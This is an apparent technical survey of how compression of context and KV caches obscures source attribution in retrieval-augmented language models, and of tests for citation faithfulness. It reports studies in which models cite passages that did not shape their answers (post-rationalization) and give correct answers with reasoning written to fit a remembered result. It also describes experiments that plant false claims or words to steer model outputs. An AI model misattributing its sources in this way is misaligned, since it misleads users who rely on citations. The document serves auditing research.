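To measure a passage's influence, an auditor has to find the passage in what the model read and change it. Compression can make this impossible. A summary may state the termination letter's date without containing the letter. After eviction, a cache may hold only some of the letter's entries, and a merged entry combines information from the letter's tokens with information from neighbouring tokens.

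### Summaries and pruned text

Suppose a compressor turns the lawyer's file into ten numbered notes, and the model answers "31 March 2025", citing note 4. The note may well give that date, but the lawyer needs to know whether the file does. In *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mody (2026) calls it "attribution laundering" to treat agreement with a compressor's text as evidence that the original sources support the answer.

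Mody's main test used ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, with five retrieved passages for each. A compressor shortened the passages, and Qwen2.5-7B answered from the result with numbered citations. An entailment model, which tests whether one text follows from another, checked each citation against both the compressed text and the original sentences.

The second check requires a link from the compressed text to its source. An extractive compressor copies whole sentences, so it can pass on each sentence's identifier, which Mody calls a declared source. RECOMP writes new summaries and provides no such identifiers, so Mody tried to recover the sources afterwards. For each unit of compressed text, the software took the ten original sentences with the most similar wording and kept each one that the entailment model classified as supporting the whole unit by itself. A citation with no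 recovered source got no credit.

The table covers 944 questions, with each compressor set to keep a quarter of the text. Precision is the share of citations that pass the check, and the answer score measures how often the response contains the expected short answers.

| Method | Text actually kept | Precision against the text the model read | Precision against the sources | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
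| No compression | 100% | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Extraction of sentences | 26% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| RECOMP summaries | 8% | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes single tokens | 26% | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

Extraction scored about the same as no compression, and its two precision figures match because the model read the original source sentences. RECOMP's citations lost their large apparent advantage over the other methods' citations when Mody checked them against the sources. RECOMP also had a higher answer score than extraction while keeping less than a third as much text. An operator who compared only answer scores would therefore choose RECOMP, even though its citations are much harder to trace.

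The figure of 0.12 doesn't mean that RECOMP made up the rest, because the search can miss sources that support an answer. In one example, the model answered that Virginia has 34 state parks and cited a summary unit that gave both this number and the number of state forests. If the retrieved passages stated the two numbers in separate sentences, neither sentence would support the whole unit, and the search would recover nothing even though the sources supported the answer. On average, the search recovered a source for only 41% of RECOMP's units. The same entailment model chose the recovered sources and scored the citations, so its errors could reinforce each other. Mody had no human labels to calibrate it.

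A second entailment model gave similar results on a sample of 100 ASQA questions, 0.78 against the summaries and 0.13 against the sources. With looser and stricter recovery thresholds, precision against the sources ranged only from 0.15 to 0.08. The gap is therefore unlikely to be specific to one entailment model, but its true size remains uncertain because these checks still require one sentence to support the whole unit.

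Mody also checked whole claims instead of citations. For RECOMP, the entailment model classified 17% of claims as unsupported by the summaries and 88% as unsupported by the recovered sources. If only declared sources count, the rate is 100%, but only because RECOMP declares none, so the checker has no text to compare the claims with. A report of unsupported claims should therefore specify which kind of source the checker used.

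LLMLingua-2's low score has a simpler remedy, which is to record where each token came from. Software could do this because LLMLingua-2 copies tokens from the source without rewriting them, but Mody's setup didn't. Gou recommends keeping the original positions, sources and timestamps of selected text because readable fragments can still be impossible to trace.

All of these scores measure support, so they can't show whether the model used note 4 or whether the compressor took the note's date from the letter. To measure influence, an auditor can apply the removal methods twice, once on the answer and once on the note. The auditor first removes note 4 and measures the change in the answer's probability. If the compressor is a language model, the note is also a model output, so the auditor can then remove the letter from the compressor's input and measure the change in the recorded note's probability.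 Because the memo gives the same date, this second test should also include a run with both documents removed.

Commercial chat services now compress long conversations in ways that make the second step harder. OpenAI's developer guide describes "compaction", which condenses earlier turns into an encrypted item that people aren't meant to interpret. The guide suggests that developers who resend the conversation themselves can drop everything before the latest such item to keep requests small. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a feature in which the model writes a summary and the API then ignores all earlier messages. A customer who keeps only what the next request needs won't have the original text to test. Because OpenAI's item is encrypted, the customer also can't check whether it includes the letter's date.

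### When eviction keeps the answer but loses the reasoning

KV eviction leaves the text intact but deletes part of what the model stored about it. Operators usually check that accuracy stays high. *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* (2026) recommends checking at the compression ratio they plan to use, because users may not notice the errors that lost evidence causes. But a correct answer can also hide lost evidence, as Ai, He and Guo found in *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (2026) when they examined the explanations that came with the answers.

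Their experiment replays a fixed reasoning trace:

1. A model with its full cache reasons about a question and finishes its reasoning.
2. The software loads the question and this reasoning into a new cache.
3. It compresses the part of the cache that holds the reasoning and protects the part that holds the question.
4. The model continues from there and writes its final answer with an explanation.

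Every method starts from the same reasoning text, so differences between methods reflect what remains in the cache, apart from random sampling variation. Ai and colleagues tested ten eviction methods, including SnapKV and StreamingLLM, and one quantization method, KIVI, which stores each number in two bits. The eviction methods kept 256 tokens, about 2% of the median reasoning length of 11,850 tokens on AIME, a mathematics competition.

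A language model judged whether each explanation was fully correct, and a human auditor agreed with it on 94.6% of 400 outputs. The table gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy, then the share of its correct answers that came with unsound reasoning, both in percent. GPQA contains multiple-choice science questions, MedCalc contains clinical calculations, and RULER tests whether the model can find facts in texts of 32,000 tokens.

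| Cache | AIME | GPQA | MedCalc | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 67.4 / 4.3 | 57.7 / 42.3 | 43.8 / 6.2 | 78.9 / 13.4 |
| KIVI | 67.4 / 4.5 | 58.8 / 55.5 | 44.0 / 8.6 | 64.3 / 17.6 |
| SnapKV | 50.0 / 65.5 | 56.7 / 76.9 | 40.0 / 13.3 | 59.5 / 29.0 |
| LagKV | 36.3 / 48.3 | 57.9 / 90.2 | 41.5 / 13.4 | 31.1 / 57.1 |
| StreamingLLM | 20.0 / 23.5 | 46.8 / 64.2 | 37.2 / 14.2 | 32.7 / 77.4 |

LagKV, which removes cache entries that look redundant, matched the full cache's accuracy on GPQA, but nine in ten of its correct answers had unsound reasoning. GPQA is multiple-choice, so a model can guess correctly, and the full cache also had a high rate of correct answers with unsound reasoning. The AIME results are stronger evidence because a model is unlikely to guess a whole number between 0 and 999.

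A model may solve different problems with a compressed cache than with the full one, so Ai and colleagues also compared the two on matched answers. They kept only the AIME cases in which the model gave the same correct answer with both caches and its reasoning with the full cache was sound. With compression, the reasoning became unsound in 4.2% of these cases for KIVI and in 15.4% to 64.8% for the eviction methods, with SnapKV the highest. KNorm and StreamingLLM had the lowest rates among the eviction methods, but the model solved only 15% and 20% of the problems with them. Those were probably the easiest problems, for which a model can write a sound explanation without its earlier reasoning.

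A likely explanation is that the trace usually states its result near the end, and methods such as SnapKV keep entries that recent tokens attended to. The compressed cache then keeps the result but loses many of the steps behind it, and the model writes a derivation to fit the result. The judge found this pattern in 94% of SnapKV's 89 correct answers with unsound reasoning. The paper gives 58% for the full cache, but bases it on 36 cases, whereas the main results imply only about eight.

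In the lawyer's system, the model might compare the letter with the email in its reasoning and decide the letter is authoritative. If eviction then deleted the comparison but left "31 March 2025", the model could give the right date and credit it to the wrong document. An auditor should read the original reasoning trace, if someone logged it, before relying on the explanation in the answer.

### Inserting a false claim

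Before compressing the cache, Ai and colleagues also inserted a sentence such as "The correct answer is 69" at the start, middle or end of the reasoning. The table shows the percentage of times the model kept its earlier answer, followed by the percentage of times it gave the false one.

| Cache | AIME | GPQA | MedCalc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 92.8 / 0.4 | 95.9 / 1.6 | 96.2 / 0.7 |
| KIVI | 90.7 / 0.5 | 92.9 / 4.3 | 92.1 / 4.0 |
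| SnapKV | 61.6 / 2.2 | 82.7 / 10.3 | 64.9 / 8.9 |
| StreamingLLM | 22.8 / 9.0 | 49.1 / 22.2 | 41.8 / 14.0 |

The position of the false claim mattered. StreamingLLM always keeps the first tokens, so a false claim at the start could survive while eviction removed the later steps that contradicted it. Methods that rank entries by attention were more likely to keep a false claim at the end, where it looked like a conclusion. Ren and colleagues found that eviction made misleading passages in documents less effective, but the false claims here were in the model's own reasoning.

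On AIME, most of the changed answers did not match the false claim. The model's output was sampled with some randomness, so a model that had lost most of its reasoning might have given a different answer even without the claim. Similarly, if StreamingLLM's changed answers on GPQA had been spread evenly over the other three options, about 17% of all answers would have matched the false claim, not far below the 22.2% observed. A control run with a harmless sentence in the same place would separate the claim's effect from this instability.

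### Why quantization did less harm

KIVI quantizes the cache without dropping tokens, so each step of the reasoning remains available, though less precisely. Ai and colleagues conclude that covering the whole trace matters more than storing it precisely. However, they didn't compare the methods at equal memory. On AIME, eviction made the cache 32 times smaller, whereas going from 16 bits to two makes it at most eight times smaller.

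MedCalc offers a fairer comparison because its reasoning is short. 256 tokens were about 20% of the reasoning, which is more data than the 12.5% that two-bit numbers take up before overhead. With the false claim inserted, the model kept its answer in 92.1% of cases with KIVI and 68.9% with the best eviction method. This supports the coverage explanation, at least for that test.

KIVI was not close to the full cache on two of the four tasks, although Ai and colleagues describe it as close on every measure. With KIVI, the rate of unsound reasoning on GPQA rose from 42.3% to 55.5%, and accuracy on RULER fell by almost 15 points. An auditor can't assume that a quantized cache behaves like the original just because it contains every token.

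### Damage that shows up in accuracy

On RULER, eight of the ten eviction methods scored between 28% and 36%, less than half the full cache's accuracy. Ai and colleagues attribute this to the task, which requires specific facts from distant passages that a model can't reconstruct once their cache entries are gone. An operator would notice the damage when testing eviction on retrieval questions but might miss it when testing on GPQA.

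It is less clear what the model lost on RULER. The procedure protects the question, but the paper doesn't specify whether the question included the 32,000-token text. If it did, the evidence was still in the cache and the model had lost only its reasoning about it. However, those eight methods also scored below the 47.9% that the model reached without any reasoning, which would be surprising if the text had been intact. An auditor can separate the two explanations by restoring only the cache entries for the passage with the fact and checking whether the answer recovers. The same test works for the termination letter in an open-weights replay with the recorded evictions.

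The replay is also harsher than normal use because it deletes almost all of a finished trace at once. Ai and colleagues repeated the AIME 2026 test with compression running while the model reasoned and a budget of 2,048 tokens. Accuracy fell from 56.7% to 26.7% with SnapKV, but none of its eight correct answers had unsound reasoning. On GPQA, the rate of unsound reasoning was 25.3% with SnapKV and 23.7% with the full cache. In these runs, compression did most of its damage by making answers wrong. The 64.8% from the matched comparison shows that a compressed cache can keep an answer after losing the reasoning behind it, but it isn't an estimate of how often this happens in a deployed system.

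### What a merged entry can reveal

After eviction, an auditor can at least tell which tokens still have entries, but a merged entry stands for several tokens at once. Not every cache that developers call compressed merges tokens. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* explains that some designs shorten the numbers stored for each token but keep roughly one entry per token. With these designs, an auditor can still mask tokens one by one.

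Zhan, Chen and Shang (2026), in *ResKV*, describe a method with simple enough arithmetic to show what merging hides. ResKV keeps the most important tokens exactly and sorts the rest into groups with similar keys. For each group, it stores the average key, the average value and the number of tokens c. A query's score with the average key equals the average of its scores with the individual keys, so

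weight of the group before normalization ≈ c · exp(average score)

Suppose a group contains two tokens with scores of 3 and 1. If stored separately, they would have unnormalized weights of e³ = 20.1 and e¹ = 2.7, so the first would have 88% of the pair's attention. The merged entry has a weight of 2 · e² = 14.8, and two tokens with scores of 2 and 2, or 1 and 3, would produce the same weight. If the auditor masks the entry and the answer changes, the pair mattered, but the entry doesn't show which token was responsible.

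Merging a passage's tokens can also reduce their combined influence. *SelKV* (2026) points out that an entry merged from several tokens usually receives about as much attention as a single token. Without the factor c, the pair's weight would be e² = 7.4, about a third of the original 22.8.

ResKV groups tokens by their keys, separately for each layer and each set of keys and values. The date in the letter and the date in the memo could share one entry even if they are thousands of tokens apart. Masking that entry would remove both copies, which avoids the problem with duplicates in leave-one-out. But the auditor needs the list of group members to know that both were removed.

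In DeepSeek-V4, the auditor can calculate which tokens an entry covers, but an entry can cover many. *Physically Partitioned KVCache Format for CPU--GPU Load Balancing in MoE Inference* (2026) reports that 20 of the 43 layers in one version use 128:1 compression. In each of those 20 layers, the six entries that contain the 600-token termination letter also contain 168 tokens from the surrounding documents, so masking all six removes those tokens too.

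In the finer 4:1 layers, two overlapping entries contain the word "March". An auditor has to mask both to remove the word, because masking only one leaves some information about it in the other. Masking both also removes part of what the layer stored about the 11 tokens around it.

To measure the influence of individual tokens within a compressed cache entry, the auditor needs the original text. The software can use it to recompute what each token contributed when the model built the entry. These contributions don't measure influence on the answer, because attention to the entry depends on the combined key and later layers respond to the combined value. To test a token's influence directly, the auditor can change it in the text, recompute the entry that contains it, and replace only that entry in the replayed cache. The change in the answer's probability measures the token's influence through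 that entry. Repeating the test for the other tokens, and for pairs of them, shows how the entry's effect is divided among its tokens.

### A planted number in a compressed cache

Some systems train the model to write the compressed entries itself, which makes the information in them even harder to assign to particular tokens, because no fixed formula combines the tokens. In *ABRIDGEKV*, Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to compress its own reasoning this way. After every 512 tokens, the model processes a set of special "pause tokens" that can attend to the whole block. The pause tokens' cache entries, an average of 128 per layer, then replace the block's entries.

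Cai and colleagues tested whether a specific fact survives this process. They inserted a sentence defining a random four-digit number, such as "Q₇ = 7391", into one block of a finished solution. They added the cue "Recall that Q₇ =" one, two, four or eight compressed blocks later and checked whether the four correct digits were the model's most likely continuation. The model recalled the number in 73% of 372 cases, compared with 98% for a model trained on the same data with a full cache. Recall was no worse after eight blocks than after one.

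Removing the compressed entries of the block that contained the number reduced recall to zero. The model couldn't have guessed a random number, so the information must have passed through those entries, and later blocks didn't hold a usable copy. An auditor can therefore trace a fact to a block of 512 tokens in such a system. The test can't show which of the block's entries held the number or which tokens each entry represents.

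Attention was a poor indicator of whether the information had survived. The model attended to the right block's entries just as strongly when it failed to recall the number as when it succeeded. So in about a quarter of the cases, the model found the right entries but they didn't hold enough information to reproduce the number. An auditor relying on attention would have credited the block in those cases too.

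The same caution applies to compressors that turn a document into a few vectors before the model reads it. *Fix the Structural Bottleneck* (2026) maps which input tokens each vector drew on, using attention weights for one compressor and the compressor's own allocation weights for another. These maps can show that two vectors cover the same part of a text, but they can't show whether either vector kept the letter's date. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) warns that such a vector can silently drop details that a later question needs.

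Average accuracy would not have revealed the loss. On 446 competition problems, Cai and colleagues' compressed model scored 43.0% and the full-cache model 43.8%, a difference within the margin of error. Mathematical reasoning may rarely depend on an arbitrary number from many blocks earlier, but questions about contracts often depend on such details. Before using a compressed cache for the lawyer's files, an operator could plant invented dates in similar documents and measure how often the model reproduces them.

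### Keeping the path back to the source

The easiest safeguard is to give each passage an identifier before the first compression step and have every later step pass it on. If a step combines several passages, its output should list all of their identifiers. Mody tested a compressor that does this for near-duplicate sentences. It keeps the most relevant sentence from each group word for word and cites every sentence in the group. This raised citation precision over plain extraction in only one of eight settings, from 0.35 to 0.42. However, the lawyer could see from the citations that both the letter and the memo gave the date.

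For a model-written summary, a list of identifiers may be too broad to help. If the compressor read the whole file to write note 4, a complete list would name every document. The compressor could instead cite the passages it relied on for each note, but an auditor would have to test those citations like any others written by a model.

The operator should also record how much text each compressor actually kept. In Mody's second dataset, which consists of questions about research papers, RECOMP kept about 1.5% of the text when set to keep 50%. For caches like ResKV's, where position doesn't determine the groups, the operator should record the members of each group and, for some methods, the merging weights. *SelKV*, for example, sets how strongly to merge each token separately, so a list of members doesn't show how much of a token went into an entry.

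Above all, the operator has to keep the original text for as long as someone might question the answer. Storage is rarely an obstacle, since the lawyer's file of 131,072 tokens is less than a megabyte as plain English text. With the original, an auditor can change the date in the letter, rerun the compressor and see whether note 4 changes. If only the notes remain, the auditor can still show that the answer depended on note 4, but can't check whether the letter gave the date in that note.

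## Checking citations and separating reading from memory

Many systems show citations beside their answers. Suppose the lawyer's model writes that the supply contract ended on 31 March 2025 and cites the termination letter. The citation is correct because the letter supports the statement, but it is faithful only if the letter also influenced the statement. The model could have taken the date from the memo or from knowledge stored in its parameters, then cited the letter because the letter gave the same date. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization.

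Faithful citations should meet two conditions that an auditor can test. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or reach it another way, for example from a different document. If someone adds irrelevant material and the answer stays the same, the citation should too.

### Planting words from the answer

Wallat and colleagues tested the second condition on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to cite its sources. The model answered questions from Natural Questions, with five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers then took a phrase, usually two to four tokens long, for which the model had cited a source, appended it to a different passage and asked the question again. A bare phrase such as "Emperor penguin" states no fact, so adding it to a passage shouldn't make the model cite that passage.

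Among answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when that passage was random. The rate was 57% for passages the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else.

These rates have no baseline, since the model might have cited some of those passages anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and added a control with the same passages but without the planted words:

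effect of planting = citation rate with the planted words − citation rate without them

Khan and Bhuyan's prompt required one citation per sentence. From each sentence of the model's answer, they took the four consecutive words with the most characters and appended them to a passage that the sentence hadn't cited. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the context.

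The control matters most when the answer already cites the altered passage elsewhere. Khan and Bhuyan picked such passages, so without planted words, the model cited them somewhere in its answer 100% of the time. With planted words, the rate was 79% to 90%, which would look like strong evidence of post-rationalization if there were no control. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the sentence in question, planting raised the rate by 10.6 to 19.7 percentage points.

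The main measure uses uncited passages, for which the control rate is zero by design. Removing the planted words restores the original input, and the model always picks the most probable token, so it repeats its original answer. The table gives the percentage of claims whose citation moved to the altered passage.

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
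| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

The three models on the right are search agents trained from the same base model with reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers. None cited measurably better than the base model, and R-Search did significantly worse on RAGTruth. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the reward never depended on the citations.

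The experiment can rule out only large improvements. For Search-R1 on Natural Questions, the 95% confidence interval for the change is −6.9 to +4.2 points, so training could have halved the base rate of 14.0% undetected. The agents also had to work with five fixed passages, although their developers had trained them to search for themselves.

*Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) describes a training method that adds rewards for valid citations and for reasoning that a judge model rates as faithful to the passages. A seven-billion-parameter model trained this way scored higher on faithfulness in every setting tested. But a judge that compares texts measures whether the passages support the answer, so this score could rise without the cited passages having any more influence on the answer.

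The meaning of a moved citation is also debatable. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the altered passage contains words from the answer, so a model told to answer from the passages might cite it for that reason. The move shows that the citation depends on wording, but not that the first answer came from memory. The model may have read the article about Ledger in the first run and cited it for good reason. Conversely, a model that answers from memory and then reliably cites the best passage would pass the test. The planted words always stood at the end of a passage, and models may favour that position, so appending four unrelated words would be a useful extra control.

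### Replacing a value in every passage

Abbas and colleagues tested the first condition by changing the facts in the passages. Their software finds a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages. It replaces that number with a false one throughout the passages and reruns the question. If the new answer contains the false number, the researchers attribute the claim to the context. If it contains the original number, which is no longer in the input, they attribute the claim to memory. They excluded questions that contained the original number and answers that contained neither number.

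When the edited passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B answered 1967, which is wrong but shows that the model took the year from the passages. When the edited passages gave 1866 instead of 1037 as the year the Seljuk Empire began, the model still answered 1037 and cited two passages that no longer contained that year.

On ASQA questions with five passages each, the share of claims from memory rose with model size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 1.2% (6 of 498) for the smallest model to 13.3% (56 of 420) for the largest, with 14 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, 15.7% (70 of 446), compared with 8.2% for a Qwen model of similar size. The four models with at least three billion parameters attached citations to between 89% and 100% of their claims from memory.

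An earlier version of the experiment produced much higher rates because the software had changed the passages but not their titles, a mistake that would be easy to repeat. If a title still read "2016 Summer Olympics", the model could get the original year from it, and the test would wrongly count the answer as memory. Human annotators disagreed with 18 of 97 labels, and this problem explained 15 of those disagreements. After the correction, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 18.7% to 8.2% on ASQA and from 16.2% to 2.4% on QAMPARI, which asks for lists of answers.

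The rate also depends on how far the false year is from the true one.

| Change in the year | Qwen2.5-7B, claims from memory | Qwen2.5-14B, claims from memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (default) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model may read an absurd year in the passages, reject it and answer from its training instead. Abbas and colleagues therefore describe their measure as resistance to contradicting evidence. It comes closest to measuring where an answer came from when the false value is plausible. In 140 cases, about a quarter of the largest Qwen model's records, the answer included the year from the passages, the year learned in training and a warning that the passages seemed wrong. The researchers counted these answers as coming from the context. Without them, the model's rate of claims from memory would be 20.0%.

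The prompt also affects the rate. Qwen2.5-7B's rate was 5.4% with no example answers and 12.6% with four. The number of passages made no clear difference.

Each label applies to one value, not the whole sentence around it. For example, one answer named the actor who played Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*, and it also gave the film's year, 1977, which came from memory. The actor's name, which the question asked for, could still have come from the cited passages.

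### Looking for memory without editing the passages

The substitution test requires generating a new answer for every claim, so Abbas and colleagues checked whether signals that take less compute could predict its result. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen claim from memory is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen claim from the context. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

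| Model | Token with and without context | Leave-one-out | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Mean | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.51 |

ContextCite scored 0.507 on Qwen2.5-7B, the only model the researchers ran it on. ContextCite estimates how much each part of the context raises the probability of an answer, whereas the substitution test checks whether the answer stays the same when the context contradicts it, so this score doesn't mean that ContextCite failed at its own task. If several passages give the same year, or the model has learned it, removing one passage changes the answer's probability little, whichever source the model used.

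Entailment models did no better than chance at distinguishing claims from memory from claims from context. Abbas and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable because a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. The argument is sound for ordinary answers, but the experiment doesn't demonstrate it because the edited passages no longer agreed with the claims from memory. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 claims from memory had its number in the cited passage, compared with 96.5% of the cited claims from context, so a simple text search would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. At least part of the poor result therefore reflects how poorly the entailment models detected changed numbers.

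The best signal compares the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the context. One version uses entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. Entropy is low if the model puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens. Asked about a famous merger without any documents, a model might give one year a probability of 0.95 and another 0.05, for an entropy of 0.20. For a private contract, it might consider ten years equally likely, for an entropy of 2.30. If the documents reduce both values to 0.10, entropy falls by only 0.10 for the merger but by 2.20 for the contract. A small drop suggests that the model already knew the answer.

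For five of the six models, entropy without the context predicted the result about as well as the change in entropy did, while entropy with the context did no better than chance. So the signal mostly measures what the model had memorized, rather than what it used to answer. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages for 220 claims, but it followed the edited passages for 191 of them.

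In practice, the number to check also wouldn't be given in advance. When the detector had to score every number in an answer, its AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.760 to 0.668.

Abbas and colleagues then asked whether a system should use this signal to flag citations as doubtful. If missing a claim from memory costs c times as much as a false alarm, flagging pays only if

share of flags that are right > 1 / (1 + c)

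If a false alarm is as bad as a missed bad citation, flagging is worthwhile only when more than half the flags are right. The best model's flags were right 45% of the time, so 55 of every 100 would fall on good citations. If a missed case is three times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 25%, and flagging reduced the weighted error total by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B but by less than 8% for each of the other models. A lawyer who can check a flagged citation in a minute may well accept many false alarms, but for most of these models the flags would be of little use.

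### How a model comes to cite a passage

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that determine whether it cites a source. They asked simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" and supplied one document, which was either relevant or about something else. They instructed the model to cite the document only for information taken from it.

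The researchers used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run into another to see what changes. They measured how strongly the model preferred an opening bracket, which starts a citation, to a full stop by subtracting the full stop's score before the softmax from the bracket's.

patching score = (preference after patching − preference in the altered run) / (preference in the original run − preference in the altered run)

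Suppose the preference is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one, a difference of 6. If copying one component's values from the first run into the second raises the preference from −2 to 1, the patch restores half that difference, for a score of 3/6 = 0.5.

The decision starts with the name "Uganda". The first layer processes the name in the document, and the model's state at the same name in the question then reflects the match. Changing only that state was enough to restore or break the citation. Many components in the middle layers also contribute. Corrupting a single attention head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the citation behaviour, but no component could produce a citation by itself.

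Van Dort and Heuss expected that if the citation depended on how the model produced its answer, the state at the answer word, "Kampala", would be central, but it was not among the most decisive parts. They conclude that citing may run in parallel with answering and rely heavily on matching names. Amplifying the citation components by 20% recovered over 90% of missing citations and hardly affected whether the answers were correct. This fits the Batman example, in which the citation moved while the answer stayed the same.

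However, the relevant and irrelevant documents differed in both the name and the fact. Testing a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would show whether the model responds to the name alone. The researchers also didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't rule out overlap between the two processes. On HotpotQA, where the model had to cite several documents, amplifying the same components only raised the share of answers with exactly the right citations from 0.1% to 2.4%. In the lawyer's file, the letter, the memo and the email all concern the same contract, so matching the contract's name would not be enough to choose between them.

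### Asking the model or reading its states

The lawyer could also ask the model where it got the date. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied how four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answer this kind of question. Each model read a one-sentence document, answered a factual question and then reported whether the answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. The researchers edited the KV cache between the answer and the report.

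Removing or replacing the document's cache entries never changed the model's report of where its answer came from, but replacing the entries for the question and answer with those from another run always did, even though the words were identical. For example, a model that had answered "Paris" after reading an irrelevant sentence would normally report its own knowledge as the source. With the question and answer entries from a run that had read "The capital of France is Paris", it reported the document instead.

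The report therefore depends on information stored while the model answered, not just on comparing the answer with the document again. But Afendulev and colleagues leave open whether this information records that the model used the document or only that a relevant document was available. They also included only runs in which the original answer and report were as expected. If the lawyer's model reports that it used the letter, that is a reason to test whether the letter affected the answer, but the report can't replace that test.

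A classifier trained on the model's states has a similar problem. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) built training examples in which only one source, the passage or the model's memory, was available. They removed a name from the passage if the model could recall it and left it in otherwise. Their classifiers separated the two kinds of answer with F1 scores of up to 0.96. The score fell to between 0.77 and 0.81 when a passage contradicted the model's knowledge, and to 0.72 when an unrelated passage happened to contain the right answer word for word.

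In ordinary use, the passage and the model's memory often agree. The classifier attributed 87% of such answers to the passage, but nobody knows the true figure. In its training examples, the name was in the text whenever the label was "context", so the classifier may have learned to detect whether the name was available in the text instead of whether the model used it. Simple classifiers that saw only the passages scored about 0.65, so the passages also gave some clues to the label.

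### Attribution scores when the model already knows the answer

Parametric knowledge also affects removal tests. If a model can give the date without the letter, removing the letter changes little. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested this by fine-tuning three models on cybersecurity documents to teach them the contents of some passages. Without any context, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 42% to 77%, and Qwen3 8B's rose from 54% to 97%.

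They then gave the models six passages for each question, three from the training documents and three from documents left out of fine-tuning. They compared the scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley before and after fine-tuning. TokenShapley estimates influence from similarities between the model's states, while the other three measure the probability of the response.

The first of their four metrics, the base-model context attribution score (BCS), tests whether the k highest-scoring passages help the original model answer correctly:

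utility = (accuracy with only the top k − accuracy without context) / (accuracy with all passages − accuracy without context)

removal impact = (accuracy with all passages − accuracy without the top k) / (accuracy with all passages − accuracy without context)

BCS = √(utility × removal impact)

If accuracy is 40% without context, 60% with all passages, 55% with only the top passage and 50% with all passages except that one, the utility is 0.75, the removal impact is 0.5 and the BCS is 0.61.

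The second metric, cross-model context attribution consistency (CAC), compares how a method ranks the passages before and after fine-tuning. It uses rank-biased overlap, which gives the most weight to the top ranks:

CAC = (1 − ρ) Σ_d ρ^(d−1) · (share of the top d passages that both rankings have in common)

with ρ = 0.5. The attribution preservation score (APS) is the harmonic mean of BCS and CAC. The fourth metric, source separation precision (SSP), is the share of passages for which a method's scores correctly indicate whether the passage came from the training documents.

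CAC was between 0.34 and 0.56 for all methods and models. TracLLM had the highest BCS in seven of nine comparisons, but its rankings were among the least consistent. After fine-tuning, the scores of the three probability-based methods shifted down, while TokenShapley's changed only slightly. On SSP, where guessing scores 0.5, no method scored above 0.52.

The low CAC values are more striking than they look, because two random rankings of six passages would average about 0.31. But fine-tuning changes more than a model's knowledge of particular passages, and methods that rely on random removals also give different results from run to run. Trinh and colleagues would have needed to compare against a model fine-tuned on unrelated text to show how much of the change came from the new knowledge.

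The SSP result is weaker evidence because the researchers kept only questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without context. The model therefore didn't need any of the six passages, whether or not it had trained on them. Removing a passage should change little in either case, so one would expect the scores to be poor at telling the two groups apart.

### Is a low score an error?

Suppose a model is asked for the date of a famous merger and gives the right one with probability 0.97 when it reads the press release and 0.93 when it doesn't. The press release's necessity score is log(0.97) − log(0.93) = 0.04, compared with 2.89 for the letter and the memo together in the contract case.

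Trinh and colleagues distinguish the influence of a passage's text from the contribution of the knowledge it contains. They think a good method should give a supporting passage a high score even if the model has also learned the same fact, because a system might otherwise discard evidence that a reader needs. Their example is a page of software documentation that correctly confirms that a command works in an older version. The model has already learned this, so the page gets a low score and may be left out of the citations.

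The score of 0.04 is still correct for a removal test, because the model would almost certainly have given the same date without the press release. Raising the score because the press release supports the answer would make it wrong about influence. The low score doesn't show that the press release is irrelevant or that the model ignored it. A system that needs evidence for readers should select passages by how well they support the answer and report influence separately.

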